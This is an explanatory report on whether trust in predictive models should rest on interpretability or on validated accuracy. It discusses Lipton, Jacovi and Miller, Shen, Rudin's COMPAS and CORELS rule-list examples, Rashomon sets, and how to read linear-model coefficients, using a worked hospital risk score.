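# Interpretable models and validated complex models as grounds for trust in prediction

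## Two grounds for trusting a predictive model

A predictive model is a function that takes features of a case and returns a predicted outcome, or the probability of one. Banks use such models to score applicants for credit, courts to estimate the chance that a defendant will offend again, and hospitals to identify the patients most likely to deteriorate. Developers usually fit the function to records of past cases instead of writing it by hand. People who act on the output need a reason to trust it, and two reasons are common. One is that a competent person has examined how the model works and found it reasonable. The other is that someone has tested the model on new cases and found its predictions accurate.

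A short formula may predict badly even if every doctor finds it sensible, and a model that nobody can follow may predict well year after year. Researchers have argued for at least a decade over whether interpretability or validated accuracy should count for more when a wrong prediction can lead to someone's death or imprisonment.

### A hospital risk score

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate each arriving patient's risk of dying within thirty days. Its records list the age, breathing rate, kidney function and other features of many thousands of earlier patients, along with their outcomes.

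A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, called its coefficient, and adds the results. A toy risk score might start at 1 percentage point, add 0.1 for every year of age above 40, add 3 if the patient breathes more than 30 times a minute, and add 4 for kidney disease. A 70-year-old with fast breathing and healthy kidneys would then have a risk of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 per cent. Each coefficient is the change in the output when its feature increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Real risk scores often use logistic regression, which computes the same kind of sum and then passes it through an S-shaped curve so that the result always lies between 0 and 100 per cent.

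A neural network also multiplies and adds, many times over. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the features, applies a simple non-linear function to it, and passes the result to the next layer, and so on until a last unit returns the risk. A network with 20 features and two layers of 100 units has 12,301 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. The non-linear functions let the effect of ten more years of age depend on every other feature at once; without them, the layers would collapse into a single linear model. The network can therefore fit patterns that no simple sum expresses, but for the same reason a reader can learn little from any single weight.

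People call such a model a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, applies the term to any formula that is too complicated for a human to understand or that its owner keeps secret. By that definition, the toy score above would become a black box if a vendor refused to publish it.

A procedure fits both kinds of model by adjusting their numbers until the outputs match the outcomes in the training data as closely as possible. A flexible model can match them closely by memorising quirks of those patients, so the developers keep back some of the records as test data and measure the errors there. As Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, they typically divide the records at random, so the training and test patients come from the same distribution. A good result on the test data therefore shows that the model works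 on other patients of the same sort.

The cases a model is used on may differ from those it was built on. The hospital may share the score with a clinic whose patients are younger, or a new drug may change who survives. Researchers call any such difference a distribution shift. The model can also cause one. If doctors treat high-scoring patients sooner, fewer of them die, and the pattern in the old records no longer holds. Lipton notes that actions based on a model may alter its environment in this way and invalidate its later predictions. Testing the model on a random split of old records cannot reveal such a change in advance.

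### What it means to read a model

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He distinguished three things they might mean by a transparent model.

The strictest sense of interpretability is simulatability, which means that a person can take the features and coefficients and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A nurse could do this by hand for the toy score. Simulatability can mean either following a single prediction or keeping the whole model in mind, and a decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, may allow only the first. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 end points, too many to keep in mind, but any one patient passes through only ten questions.

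Decomposability requires each input, coefficient and step to make sense by itself, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind. Age easily meets this requirement, but a feature that an earlier program computed by blending thirty laboratory values does not. A linear model built on such features can hardly be called readable. Lipton warns that even a coefficient that looks intuitive can change depending on which other features the model includes.

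Lipton's last sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. The guarantee would matter more to a hospital that refits its score automatically every month than to the doctor at the bedside. In an earlier KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton observes that people outside machine learning who ask for interpretability rarely mean algorithmic transparency.

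Lipton's three senses are still in use, though their meanings have shifted somewhat. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by them and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. However, it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the calculation from input to output is open to inspection, while Lipton used the term for the training process.

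A model can be transparent in one sense and opaque in another. Statisticians understand the training procedure of a logistic regression on 5,000 laboratory features well, but nobody could work through its sum by hand. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, and that a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He adds that humans are transparent in none of the three senses, which is a reason to hesitate before trusting a doctor's judgement while demanding full transparency of a model. In this report, a readable model is a model of any type whose whole calculation a person can follow.

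### Trust and warranted trust

Authors often justify readable models by saying that people will trust them. Lipton asked what trust could mean here. If it is confidence that a model will perform well, then sufficient accuracy is enough to justify it, and being able to read the model adds nothing. If trust is a feeling of ease, a person may have it for no good reason. Trust might also mean confidence that the model will perform well on the real objectives and in the real setting, where these differ from the ones in training. Or it might mean that a person is comfortable handing control to the model, and then it matters which cases the model gets right as well as how many.

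*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes trust in a model from the trustworthiness that would justify it. On its account, a person trusts a model when she believes it can keep to a contract, meaning a stated behaviour such as correct predictions or equal treatment of two groups, and accepts that she will suffer if it does not. Trust therefore requires risk. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, whether or not anyone trusts it, and a person can also trust a model that is not trustworthy.

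On this definition, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by measuring how much people trust the model, changing how well it works, and then measuring their trust again. For example, the hospital could run a simulation in which it replaces its risk score with random numbers and leaves the screen as it was. If the staff rely on the numbers as much as before, their trust didn't depend on whether the score worked. Jacovi and Miller use an attractive interface as their example of a bad cause of trust, and cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. They accept the odd consequence that someone who relies on an excellent model because she likes its colours has unwarranted trust, even if the model never fails.

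Trust should match the model's abilities, so more trust is not always better. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review, calls this calibration. Jacovi and Miller reserve the word "trust" for machines to which people attribute intentions, and allow "reliance" for other machines. Few people attribute intentions to a risk score, so warranted trust in one means relying on it for a stated use, with evidence that it will succeed at that use.

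Jacovi and Miller name two sources of warranted trust, which correspond closely to reading a model and testing it. The intrinsic source is the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model really reaches its output, and that process must agree with what she already believes good reasoning looks like. A small decision tree for a specialised medical task gives a layman no intrinsic trust, since he can follow every branch without knowing whether the branches are right. For an expert, agreement is evidence about the model only so far as her expectations are a good guide to what predicts the outcome, an important condition that Jacovi and Miller do not emphasise.

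Extrinsic trust is based on a model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor for a long record of correct diagnoses rather than for citing good studies. The user in effect trusts the evaluation, which can come from test sets, the model's record after deployment, or an expert's opinion. An expert may form that opinion by reading the model, so reading does not always lead to intrinsic trust. When a cardiologist reads a risk score and approves it, a patient who relies on her approval has extrinsic trust, because he has not inspected the score himself.

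According to Jacovi and Miller, an evaluation deserves trust only if the data represent the cases that matter and record outcomes correctly, the situation doesn't shift much over time, and the measure captures what the model is trusted to do (the "contract"). A hospital can violate all of these conditions without noticing. Its records may miss deaths after discharge, its treatments change, and a good average can hide bad predictions for young patients.

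They also give an example of what reading a model might add to knowing its accuracy. A model might answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss, but an explanation could reveal that it is usually right for one group of people and usually wrong for another. A user could then tell when to believe the model, even though its accuracy had not changed. The example is fair, but a test that reported results separately for each group could have revealed the same pattern, provided somebody had thought to look at those groups.

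### Trust as a contract

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, takes over the idea of a contract and turns it into something closer to a statistical problem. Max Shen, then at the biotechnology company Genentech, treats a model as a tool and asks only about its behaviour. His trust contract has three parts: the population of cases the model will face, the tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule that turns the measurements into success or failure. For the hospital, the population might be all adults who arrive next year. The task might be to count how many of the patients who die within thirty days had received a high-risk flag. The rule might demand at least 85 per cent. (A real contract would limit false alarms too, since a score that flags everybody would pass this one.)

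The question is then how likely the model is to succeed on the contract given the available evidence, which Shen writes as a conditional probability:

P(success on the contract | B)

B stands for a collection of what Shen calls behaviour certificates. Each certificate pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about how the model will behave. Shen proposes grading each one from 1 to 5 on three scales: whether the conclusion follows, how much it bears on the contract, and whether people can understand it. He reports that a frequent mistake with early medical models was to take good results on hospital A's patients as evidence of good results at hospital B. The evidence was sound, but it only supported a conclusion about patients like those at hospital A.

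Reading a model can also produce a certificate. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis of an image classifier finds that it uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so it will probably fail on sauce without a spoon and on spoons without sauce. The framework therefore does not rule out reading, and a finding from reading is judged the same way as a test result, by how well it predicts success on the contract.

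If the hospital has defined its task clearly and can collect plenty of cases from the population it cares about, it can estimate the model's success directly. Suppose the hospital requires the score to flag at least 85 per cent of the patients who die, and in testing it flagged 90 per cent. If that figure rests on 400 deaths, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 87 to 93 per cent, so the score appears to meet the requirement. If it rests on 40 deaths, the interval runs from about 81 to 99 per cent, so the score may fall short. Collecting more cases would settle the matter without anyone having to look inside the model.

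Sometimes no such cases exist. The patients of the next epidemic have not fallen ill yet, and a hospital that wants its score to be "fair" may not have decided what that means. Evaluators then have to infer success from other evidence, such as results on substitute populations, facts about the training, or knowledge of how the model works. Shen prefers estimation wherever it is possible. Most of the serious disagreement about reading and testing models concerns situations where estimation is impossible or where people wrongly believe it is possible.

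Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is enough to evaluate trust in it, and that being able to read it is unnecessary. He ranks access to a model by levels: not knowing that it exists, knowing of it but running it only to a limited extent, running it at will, and running it while also seeing how it works. His reasoning is that trust concerns behaviour on some tasks and data, and anyone who can run a model at will can observe its behaviour on any tasks and data. He adds that reading alone is not enough for complex models, as programmers who have reasoned their way through a long program still run it before they rely on it.

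Shen's argument is valid given his definitions, but the second premise assumes a lot, because freedom to run the model on any data is of little help to someone who does not have the right data. Shen concedes that the effort can be enormous in practice, and that reading the model can reduce the data needed and works better when nobody has fully specified the contract. He and Lipton partly disagree here. Lipton thinks people ask for interpretations because goals such as ethics and legality are hard to express as a number to optimise, while Shen would have them work harder at writing those goals down.

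### The dispute

Rudin and her colleagues write in their survey that it is "universally agreed that interpretability is a key element of trust". The agreement is not universal. Shen disputed the claim in a paper a year later, and the disagreement was already public by then.

Some people want readable models wherever errors are serious. Rich Caruana, in the talk abstract *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, argues that people in health care need to be able to understand, validate, edit and ultimately trust a model. His best-known case, which Lipton also recounts, is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. He accepts that readable models are usually less accurate and regards this as a real drawback. Rudin (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a talk with the same title as the survey, is less willing to concede this. She says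 black boxes are popular partly because they are easier to build and profit from.

Kuhn and Johnson take the opposite view in their textbook *Applied Predictive Modeling*. If someone has properly validated a complex model, they write, "it may be improper to use a model that is built for interpretation" when a better predictor is available. Machine Learning Mastery's *Model Prediction Accuracy Versus Interpretation in Machine Learning*, which quotes the passage, doubts that "but I validated my model" would serve as a defence at an inquest. That may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital determine which of two scores would lead to fewer patient deaths.

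The two camps met on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at the machine learning conference NIPS, now called NeurIPS. The symposium description, NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, announced a moderated debate but also stated that plain black-box models "will not suffice" for self-driving cars. NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists three speakers. Caruana and Simard also helped organise the symposium, according to its proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017). Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, spoke against the need for interpretability.

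Second-hand accounts of the debate agree on the main lines. Caruana argued that faults in the testing come to light only if people can interpret the model. LeCun answered that testing is what counts in the end, and pointed to medicines that doctors used long before anyone knew how they worked. The accounts may not quite match his emphasis. LeCun made a related argument in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, written after another talk at the same conference. He wrote that, in the history of technology, useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He was defending learning methods that lack a theory, which is a different issue from whether a doctor can understand a particular risk score.

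Some authors take a position in between. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, finds it acceptable in many applications for an algorithm to exploit complicated statistical correlations, as long as they are not misleading. Caruana and LeCun could both agree with this, but they would disagree about whether to check the correlations by inspecting them or by testing the model in conditions where they might not hold.

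Any account of when to trust a predictive model has to begin with what a person can learn about the model's future success by reading it, even coefficient by coefficient. It also has to establish what a test on new data shows, and for which patients. Advocates of both grounds tend to pass quickly over the sense check, in which an expert compares a model's features, signs or reasons with what she expected and accepts or rejects the model accordingly. When the two disagree, either the model or the expert may be wrong.

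## The argument for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of deploying a black box and then fitting a second model to explain it. Her article, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, concerns decisions with serious consequences, such as bail, parole and medical treatment. The argument goes roughly like this:

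1. A readable model is its own explanation, and the explanation is exact, because following it means doing the model's own calculation.
2. On structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful features such as age or number of arrests, a readable model need not be less accurate than a black box.
3. People can find faults in a readable model, contest its outputs and combine them with facts outside the database. With a black box all of this is much harder.
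4. Anyone who wants to use a black box for a serious decision therefore owes a special justification.

The conclusion depends most on the claim about accuracy. If doctors using a black box could save many patients whom they would lose with any readable model, they could easily justify using it.

### What an exact explanation explains

A nurse using the toy hospital score can show a patient the whole sum behind the patient's 7 per cent risk. A separate explanation of a black box can only approximate the model because, as Rudin points out, an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it.

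Rudin also says that such an explanation describes how the model works rather than how the world works. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish the two by calling a model interpretable if people can understand its structure, and explainable if they can also connect that structure to what they know about the subject. They note that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong gravitational constant. Likewise, if a misprint in the hospital score added 1 point for each year of age instead of 0.1, the score would be just as easy to read. A doctor would notice the mistake only because she already knows something about age and death. An exact explanation lets her use that knowledge, but it is not evidence that the model is right.

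Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted to make it useful to people or consistent with knowledge of the field, for example by requiring the predicted risk to rise with the number of past crimes. This includes models whose whole calculation a person cannot follow. She thinks each field needs its own definition. This flexibility makes accurate interpretable models easier to find, but models that qualify only under the loosest definitions no longer offer the exact explanation that the argument started from.

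### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), keeps the formula secret. The tool takes 137 variables from a questionnaire and returns a score from 1 to 10. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), courts had used it to assess more than a million offenders since 1998.

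Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, set out to learn whether a much simpler model could do as well. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this one from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new offence within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new offence.
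- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new offence.
- Otherwise, predict none.

It looks like something a probation officer might scribble on a card, but CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty that each rule adds to a list's total. In the main experiments it was 0.005, so CORELS added a rule only if the rule corrected at least 5 more cases in every 1,000. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists rule by rule and calculates, for each unfinished list, the lowest total that any completion of it could reach. If that total is worse than that of the best complete list found so far, the algorithm discards the unfinished list and all its possible completions. When no lists remain to examine, the best one found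 is provably the best of its kind on the training data. Older methods choose one rule at a time and offer no such proof, so a poor result from them could mean either that no good short list exists or that the search missed it.

Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, built lists from nine of them and tested on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. On average, the lists were right in 66.5 per cent of cases and COMPAS in 66.0 per cent, and both figures varied by nearly 2 points from part to part. Eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, performed about the same.

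Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, also found that a linear model with two features, age and number of prior convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. They then showed short descriptions of 1,000 defendants to people recruited online who had no presumed experience of criminal justice. The recruits' pooled answers were right in 67 per cent of cases, against 65.2 per cent for COMPAS, a difference that Dartmouth describes as statistically insignificant. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got 64 per cent for people, 65 for COMPAS and 68 for their own logistic regression.

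These results are good evidence that the 137 variables added no accuracy in Broward County, but weaker evidence about whether complexity improves prediction. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand, and that it would probably be a readable model if the company published it. The comparison with random forests bears more directly on whether complicated models predict better, but the algorithms had only a few simple facts about each defendant, such as age bracket and number of priors, which left a flexible method little to find.

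Accuracy is also a coarse measure. In the 1,000 cases that Dressel and Farid used, 48 per cent of defendants reoffended, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right 52 per cent of the time. Accuracy is almost useless when the outcome is rare. Lin and colleagues looked at arrests for violent crime, which involved 11 per cent of the defendants, and found that COMPAS and their logistic regression were each right 89 per cent of the time, the same as if they had predicted that nobody would be arrested for violent crime.

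They therefore also measured how well each method ranked people, using the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend. On two other sets of records, they gave their regression ten more facts about each offender, including work history and drug use. Its yes-or-no accuracy barely changed, but its ranking improved. In one of these sets, where 9 per cent of people returned to prison, the half that the expanded regression rated riskiest contained 80 per cent of those who returned. The half that lay participants rated riskiest contained 58 per cent, which is little better than chance. That difference would matter to an agency deciding whom to supervise, but comparing accuracies alone would have hidden it. The result counts against inferring that two features are enough because two models are equally accurate. It doesn't count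 against readable models, since the expanded regression was still fairly simple.

### Typing errors

Rudin adds that a long questionnaire is prone to data-entry errors in practice. If each of 130 answers has a 1 per cent chance of containing a typing error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. For the three facts in the rule list, it is about 3 per cent. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) cites documented cases in which defendants received wrong COMPAS scores because of mistakes in their criminal records and had no way to correct the decision afterwards.

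The calculation counts errors but not their effects on predictions. One wrong answer may hardly change a weighted sum of 137 variables, but in the rule list, recording three priors instead of four for a 30-year-old changes the prediction from a new offence to none. The rule list should have far fewer errors, but each is more likely to change the prediction. Only a study of real data entry could show which effect is larger.

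Publishing a formula doesn't prevent such errors either. Angelino and colleagues mention the public-safety assessment, a transparent score with nine factors. Officials miscalculated it in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit. Such mistakes are easier to find when the defendant's lawyer can redo the sum, and this seems to me a better argument for the short list than the 73 per cent.

### Finding faults and contesting scores

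Rudin came to readable models through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data were a messy mix of free-text repair tickets, cable accounts going back to the 1890s and records from a new programme of manhole inspections. On any fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by noticing what looked wrong in the results, then correcting the data and their assumptions about how the records were produced. Their most accurate predictors were simple models with meaningful features.

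This is a good reason to build a readable model during development, even if the hospital or power company later uses something else. Once the team has cleaned the data, it can also train a black box on them and see whether that model does better. Rudin accepts that black boxes can serve as baselines in this way. The grid study supports the stronger conclusion that the readable model should also be used in practice, but only because the final comparison favoured it.

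People can also discover a bad prediction without being able to read the model. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as good while ash was settling on people's cars. The ash and the output of other models exposed the error. Rudin complains that outsiders will never learn what caused it. A model they could read would have helped them diagnose the error, and perhaps prevent the next one.

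Secrecy can mislead a model's critics as well as its users. The COMPAS documentation describes a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest lower the score. If that is right, first-time defendants with no other risk factors should have the lowest scores for their age, and those scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age. Rudin and colleagues plotted the Broward County scores and found a bent line, which fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33 and by only 0.021 after 50. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had concluded that COMPAS gave black defendants higher scores even after allowing for their criminal history. Its analysis assumed a straight line, so the conclusion may not hold. The reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues, which a published formula would have made unnecessary, rests on assumptions that only the company could check.

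Contesting a score mostly requires that the model be published. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) lists possible violations of due process and the difficulty of checking the inputs among the problems with secret scores. A court could solve much of this by publishing even a complicated model and letting the defence run it. A short model also lets a lawyer object to the rule itself. Anyone who reads the CORELS list can see that it predicts a new offence for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, and a lawyer can argue that this is unjust however accurate the rule is. That is a reason to want readable models in court, but it has little to do with whether their predictions will be right.

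Rudin's example of a fact outside the database is the seriousness of the current charge, which COMPAS ignores. Judges have to allow for it themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A list of the model's inputs would be enough to tell them, and Rudin concedes elsewhere in the article that people at least know which variables a published black box uses. Working out how far to adjust the score is harder. If a doctor knows that a patient has just finished chemotherapy, she can see from the toy hospital score that no item covers it directly, but not how many points to add. For that she needs data on such patients or her own judgement.

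### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, meaning that it isn't a general law. Her evidence includes the recidivism studies, the New York grid and a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Her group won a prize with an additive model, which passes each feature through its own curve and adds up the results. The readable entries predicted as well as the others. She also argues that journals reward large differences between algorithms, so researchers tune their own methods carefully and competing ones badly. Researchers who specialise in readable models may do the same.

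Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a mathematical reason to expect simple models to hold up on new cases. Let |F| be the number of different models a training procedure could have chosen, and n the number of training cases, drawn independently from the population of interest. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of those models satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

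A procedure that builds a list of three rules from 122 conditions fixed in advance can produce about 28 million lists. With 6,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the true error of the chosen list exceeds its training error by at most about 4 percentage points. For a large neural network, |F| is too large for this bound to be useful. However, the advantage of the rule list mostly disappears once there are test data. A finished model evaluated on new test cases counts as a single candidate, so |F| = 1, and 1,000 test cases give a margin of about 4 points whether or not anyone can read the model.

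Rudin's comparisons date from 2019 or earlier, and the strongest methods for tables have changed since. In 2025 Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The earlier methods included boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The same year, Erickson and colleagues launched a benchmark called TabArena and found that boosted trees were still competitive on practical datasets, while pre-trained networks were particularly strong on the smaller ones. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that all competent methods perform alike on structured data. But a method can lead a ranking by a tiny margin on every dataset, so a hospital would have to test the methods on its own records to find out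 how many correct predictions it would lose by choosing an additive model.

Even a small difference in accuracy may matter. If a readable score misclassifies one more patient in every hundred than a complex model does, a hospital that admits 20,000 patients a year will make 200 more mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the mistakes affect patients and on what the hospital gains from being able to read the score.

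Rudin agrees that the choice of method makes a large difference for images, speech and text. The raw features are pixels or sound samples, which mean nothing individually, and nobody has found a formula short enough to read that recognises faces or transcribes speech as well as a large network. For images, Rudin proposes the prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of one sparrow with the head of another, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they come from. A person can read the final sum, but an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities, so the person can see that two heads were rated as alike but can't follow why. Rudin and Carlson write that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model, even for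 deep neural networks, a claim that is plausible only under Rudin's broad definition of interpretability.

In some fields, scientists accept models that are harder to read. Gambhir and colleagues describe a trade-off between how interpretable a model is and how many patterns it can express. They see little need for interpretability when a network merely speeds up an existing physical simulation, because physicists can compare its output with the original simulation's. They also mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and is extremely hard to interpret.

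Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain serious decisions when a readable model performs equally well. She also proposes a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule makes sense even to someone who expects the black box to be more accurate, because it replaces an assumption with a measurement. Companies have little reason to volunteer the figure, since it is hard to charge for a model made of three short rules. Rudin admits that applying the ban too broadly could drive companies out of areas where they might do some good.

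### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason why accurate readable models might exist in so many fields. It concerns the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about equally well on the same data. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 very ill patients and two features, fast breathing and low blood oxygen:

| Patients | Number | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 40 | 30 |
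| Fast breathing only | 10 | 5 |
| Low oxygen only | 10 | 5 |
| Neither sign | 40 | 4 |

The rule "predict death if the patient breathes fast" is right for 76 of them, and so are the rules that instead require low oxygen, both signs, or at least one sign. No model that uses only these two features, however complex, can do better on these records, because exactly half of the 20 patients with only one sign died. Any of these short rules could therefore replace a neural network fitted to the same data without losing accuracy.

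Rudin generalises from cases like this. Limited data often can't distinguish between many different models, and she sees a sign of this in how often very different algorithms perform alike. She argues that if the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains some that a simpler function could approximate, and so it probably contains a simple model. She credits the formal version to work with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, and presents the idea as a hypothesis. The inference from a large set to a simple model is doubtful. Engineers can train many image classifiers that are about equally accurate and differ in their details, but none of them is a list of three rules.

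The same fact also weakens what people can learn by reading. A doctor who sees only the breathing rule may conclude that oxygen doesn't matter, and a colleague who sees only the oxygen rule may conclude the reverse. Both have read an accurate model correctly. The statistician Leo Breiman, who named the effect after Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting witnesses, made this point in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* in 2001. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, he noted, and many of the resulting equations usually fit within 1 per cent of the best. Each gives a different account of which variables are important. (What a single coefficient means within one such equation is a further problem.)

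The same thing happens with the recidivism data. Across the ten rounds of testing, Angelino and colleagues found two main versions of the optimal list. One predicts a new offence for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors and the other doesn't, so the prediction for someone in that group depends on which tenth of the records the researchers happened to leave out. Dressel and Farid's pooled participants were about as accurate as COMPAS but disagreed with it about 308 of the 1,000 defendants. Any of those 308 defendants could fairly ask why the court prefers one to the other, and the court couldn't justify its choice by overall accuracy.

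Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, since experts can choose whichever accurate model they find easiest to interpret. They lose no accuracy on the existing data by doing so. If an expert's knowledge is sound, her choice may even improve predictions for new patients, because models that agree on the old records can differ on new ones, and the more plausible model may predict better. However, Jacovi and Miller's intrinsic trust depends on finding that a model's reasoning agrees with what an expert already believes. If she has picked the model from a large set because it agrees with her, that agreement gives her no new evidence about whether it is right.

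### When a less accurate model might help patients more

The bioethicist Alex John London defends accuracy in medicine with LeCun's comparison to unexplained drugs, using aspirin as his example. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is firm assurance of a compensating benefit. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, apply the phrase to London's own preference for accuracy. They grant for the sake of argument that readable models may be less accurate, but claim that patients may sometimes do better with them.

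Advocates of readable models argue mainly that a prediction helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it sensibly. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is stronger among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and those who find it opaque. Some pathologists also told researchers that they wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. For that purpose, they did not need the tool to be very accurate.

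A made-up example shows how the argument could work. Suppose doctors alone reach the right decision for 80 patients in 100, a black box for 90 and a readable model for 87. If doctors follow the black box in 40 per cent of cases, chosen at random, and their own judgement in the rest, they will be right for 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 80 = 84 patients. If they follow the readable model in 80 per cent of cases, they will be right for 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 80 = 85.6. The less accurate model leads to more right decisions, but only because doctors follow it twice as often. If they followed it in 50 per cent of cases, they would be right for 83.5 patients and the black box would be the better choice.

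London's side can reply that the weaker model is still less trustworthy for prediction. If doctors ignore better advice, the hospital should try to change that, say by training them or showing them the black box's record, before it settles for worse advice. Hatherley and colleagues would answer that designers have to work with doctors' reluctance even if it is a prejudice. In the terms of Shen's trust contract, the two sides are partly judging different things, since London asks whether the model predicts correctly and Hatherley and colleagues ask whether patients recover when doctors use it.

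Accuracy on test data is incomplete evidence that either model helps patients. Hatherley and colleagues observe that, when they wrote, even the most accurate medical systems had shown little benefit to patients. Their own argument also lacks evidence of benefit. It depends on doctors making better use of a model they can read, but they report no trial in which patients fared better with a readable, less accurate model. A hospital could run such a trial by randomly assigning wards to one model or the other and counting the deaths under each.

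## What a coefficient says and does not say

The argument for readable models assumes that people learn something useful by reading them. In a linear model, they read the coefficients. The toy hospital score has a coefficient of 0.1 for each year of age above 40, which shows a doctor exactly how the score uses age. She may also want to know whether older patients die more often than younger ones or, for a feature such as smoking or blood pressure, what would happen to a patient who changed it. The coefficient alone doesn't answer either question, although people often read it as if it did.

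In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) formally distinguish a feature's influence on a model's calculation from its association with the outcome in patients. A feature influences a linear model if its coefficient is not zero. It is associated with the outcome if knowing only its value changes the probability of some outcomes. A feature can influence the best possible model without being associated with the outcome.

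Even a real association doesn't show what would happen if the input were changed. Fever is associated with infection, so a model that predicts infection will probably give temperature a positive coefficient. Paracetamol would lower the temperature, and the model's output with it, but the infection would remain. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) make the same point about treating symptoms and warn that advice derived from a model's inputs may change only the model's output.

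### Units and zero points

A coefficient's size depends on the unit of its variable, so it can mislead readers about how much the variable affects the score. In the toy score, the coefficient is 4 for kidney disease and 0.1 for each year of age. Kidney disease is either present or absent, so it adds at most 4 points, while a 90-year-old is 50 years past the starting point and gets 5 points for age. Counting age in decades would change its coefficient from 0.1 to 1 without altering any patient's score. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, an article for epidemiologists, Westreich and Greenland (2013) prefer decades to years and packs of cigarettes a day to single cigarettes, because small units can make coefficients misleadingly small.

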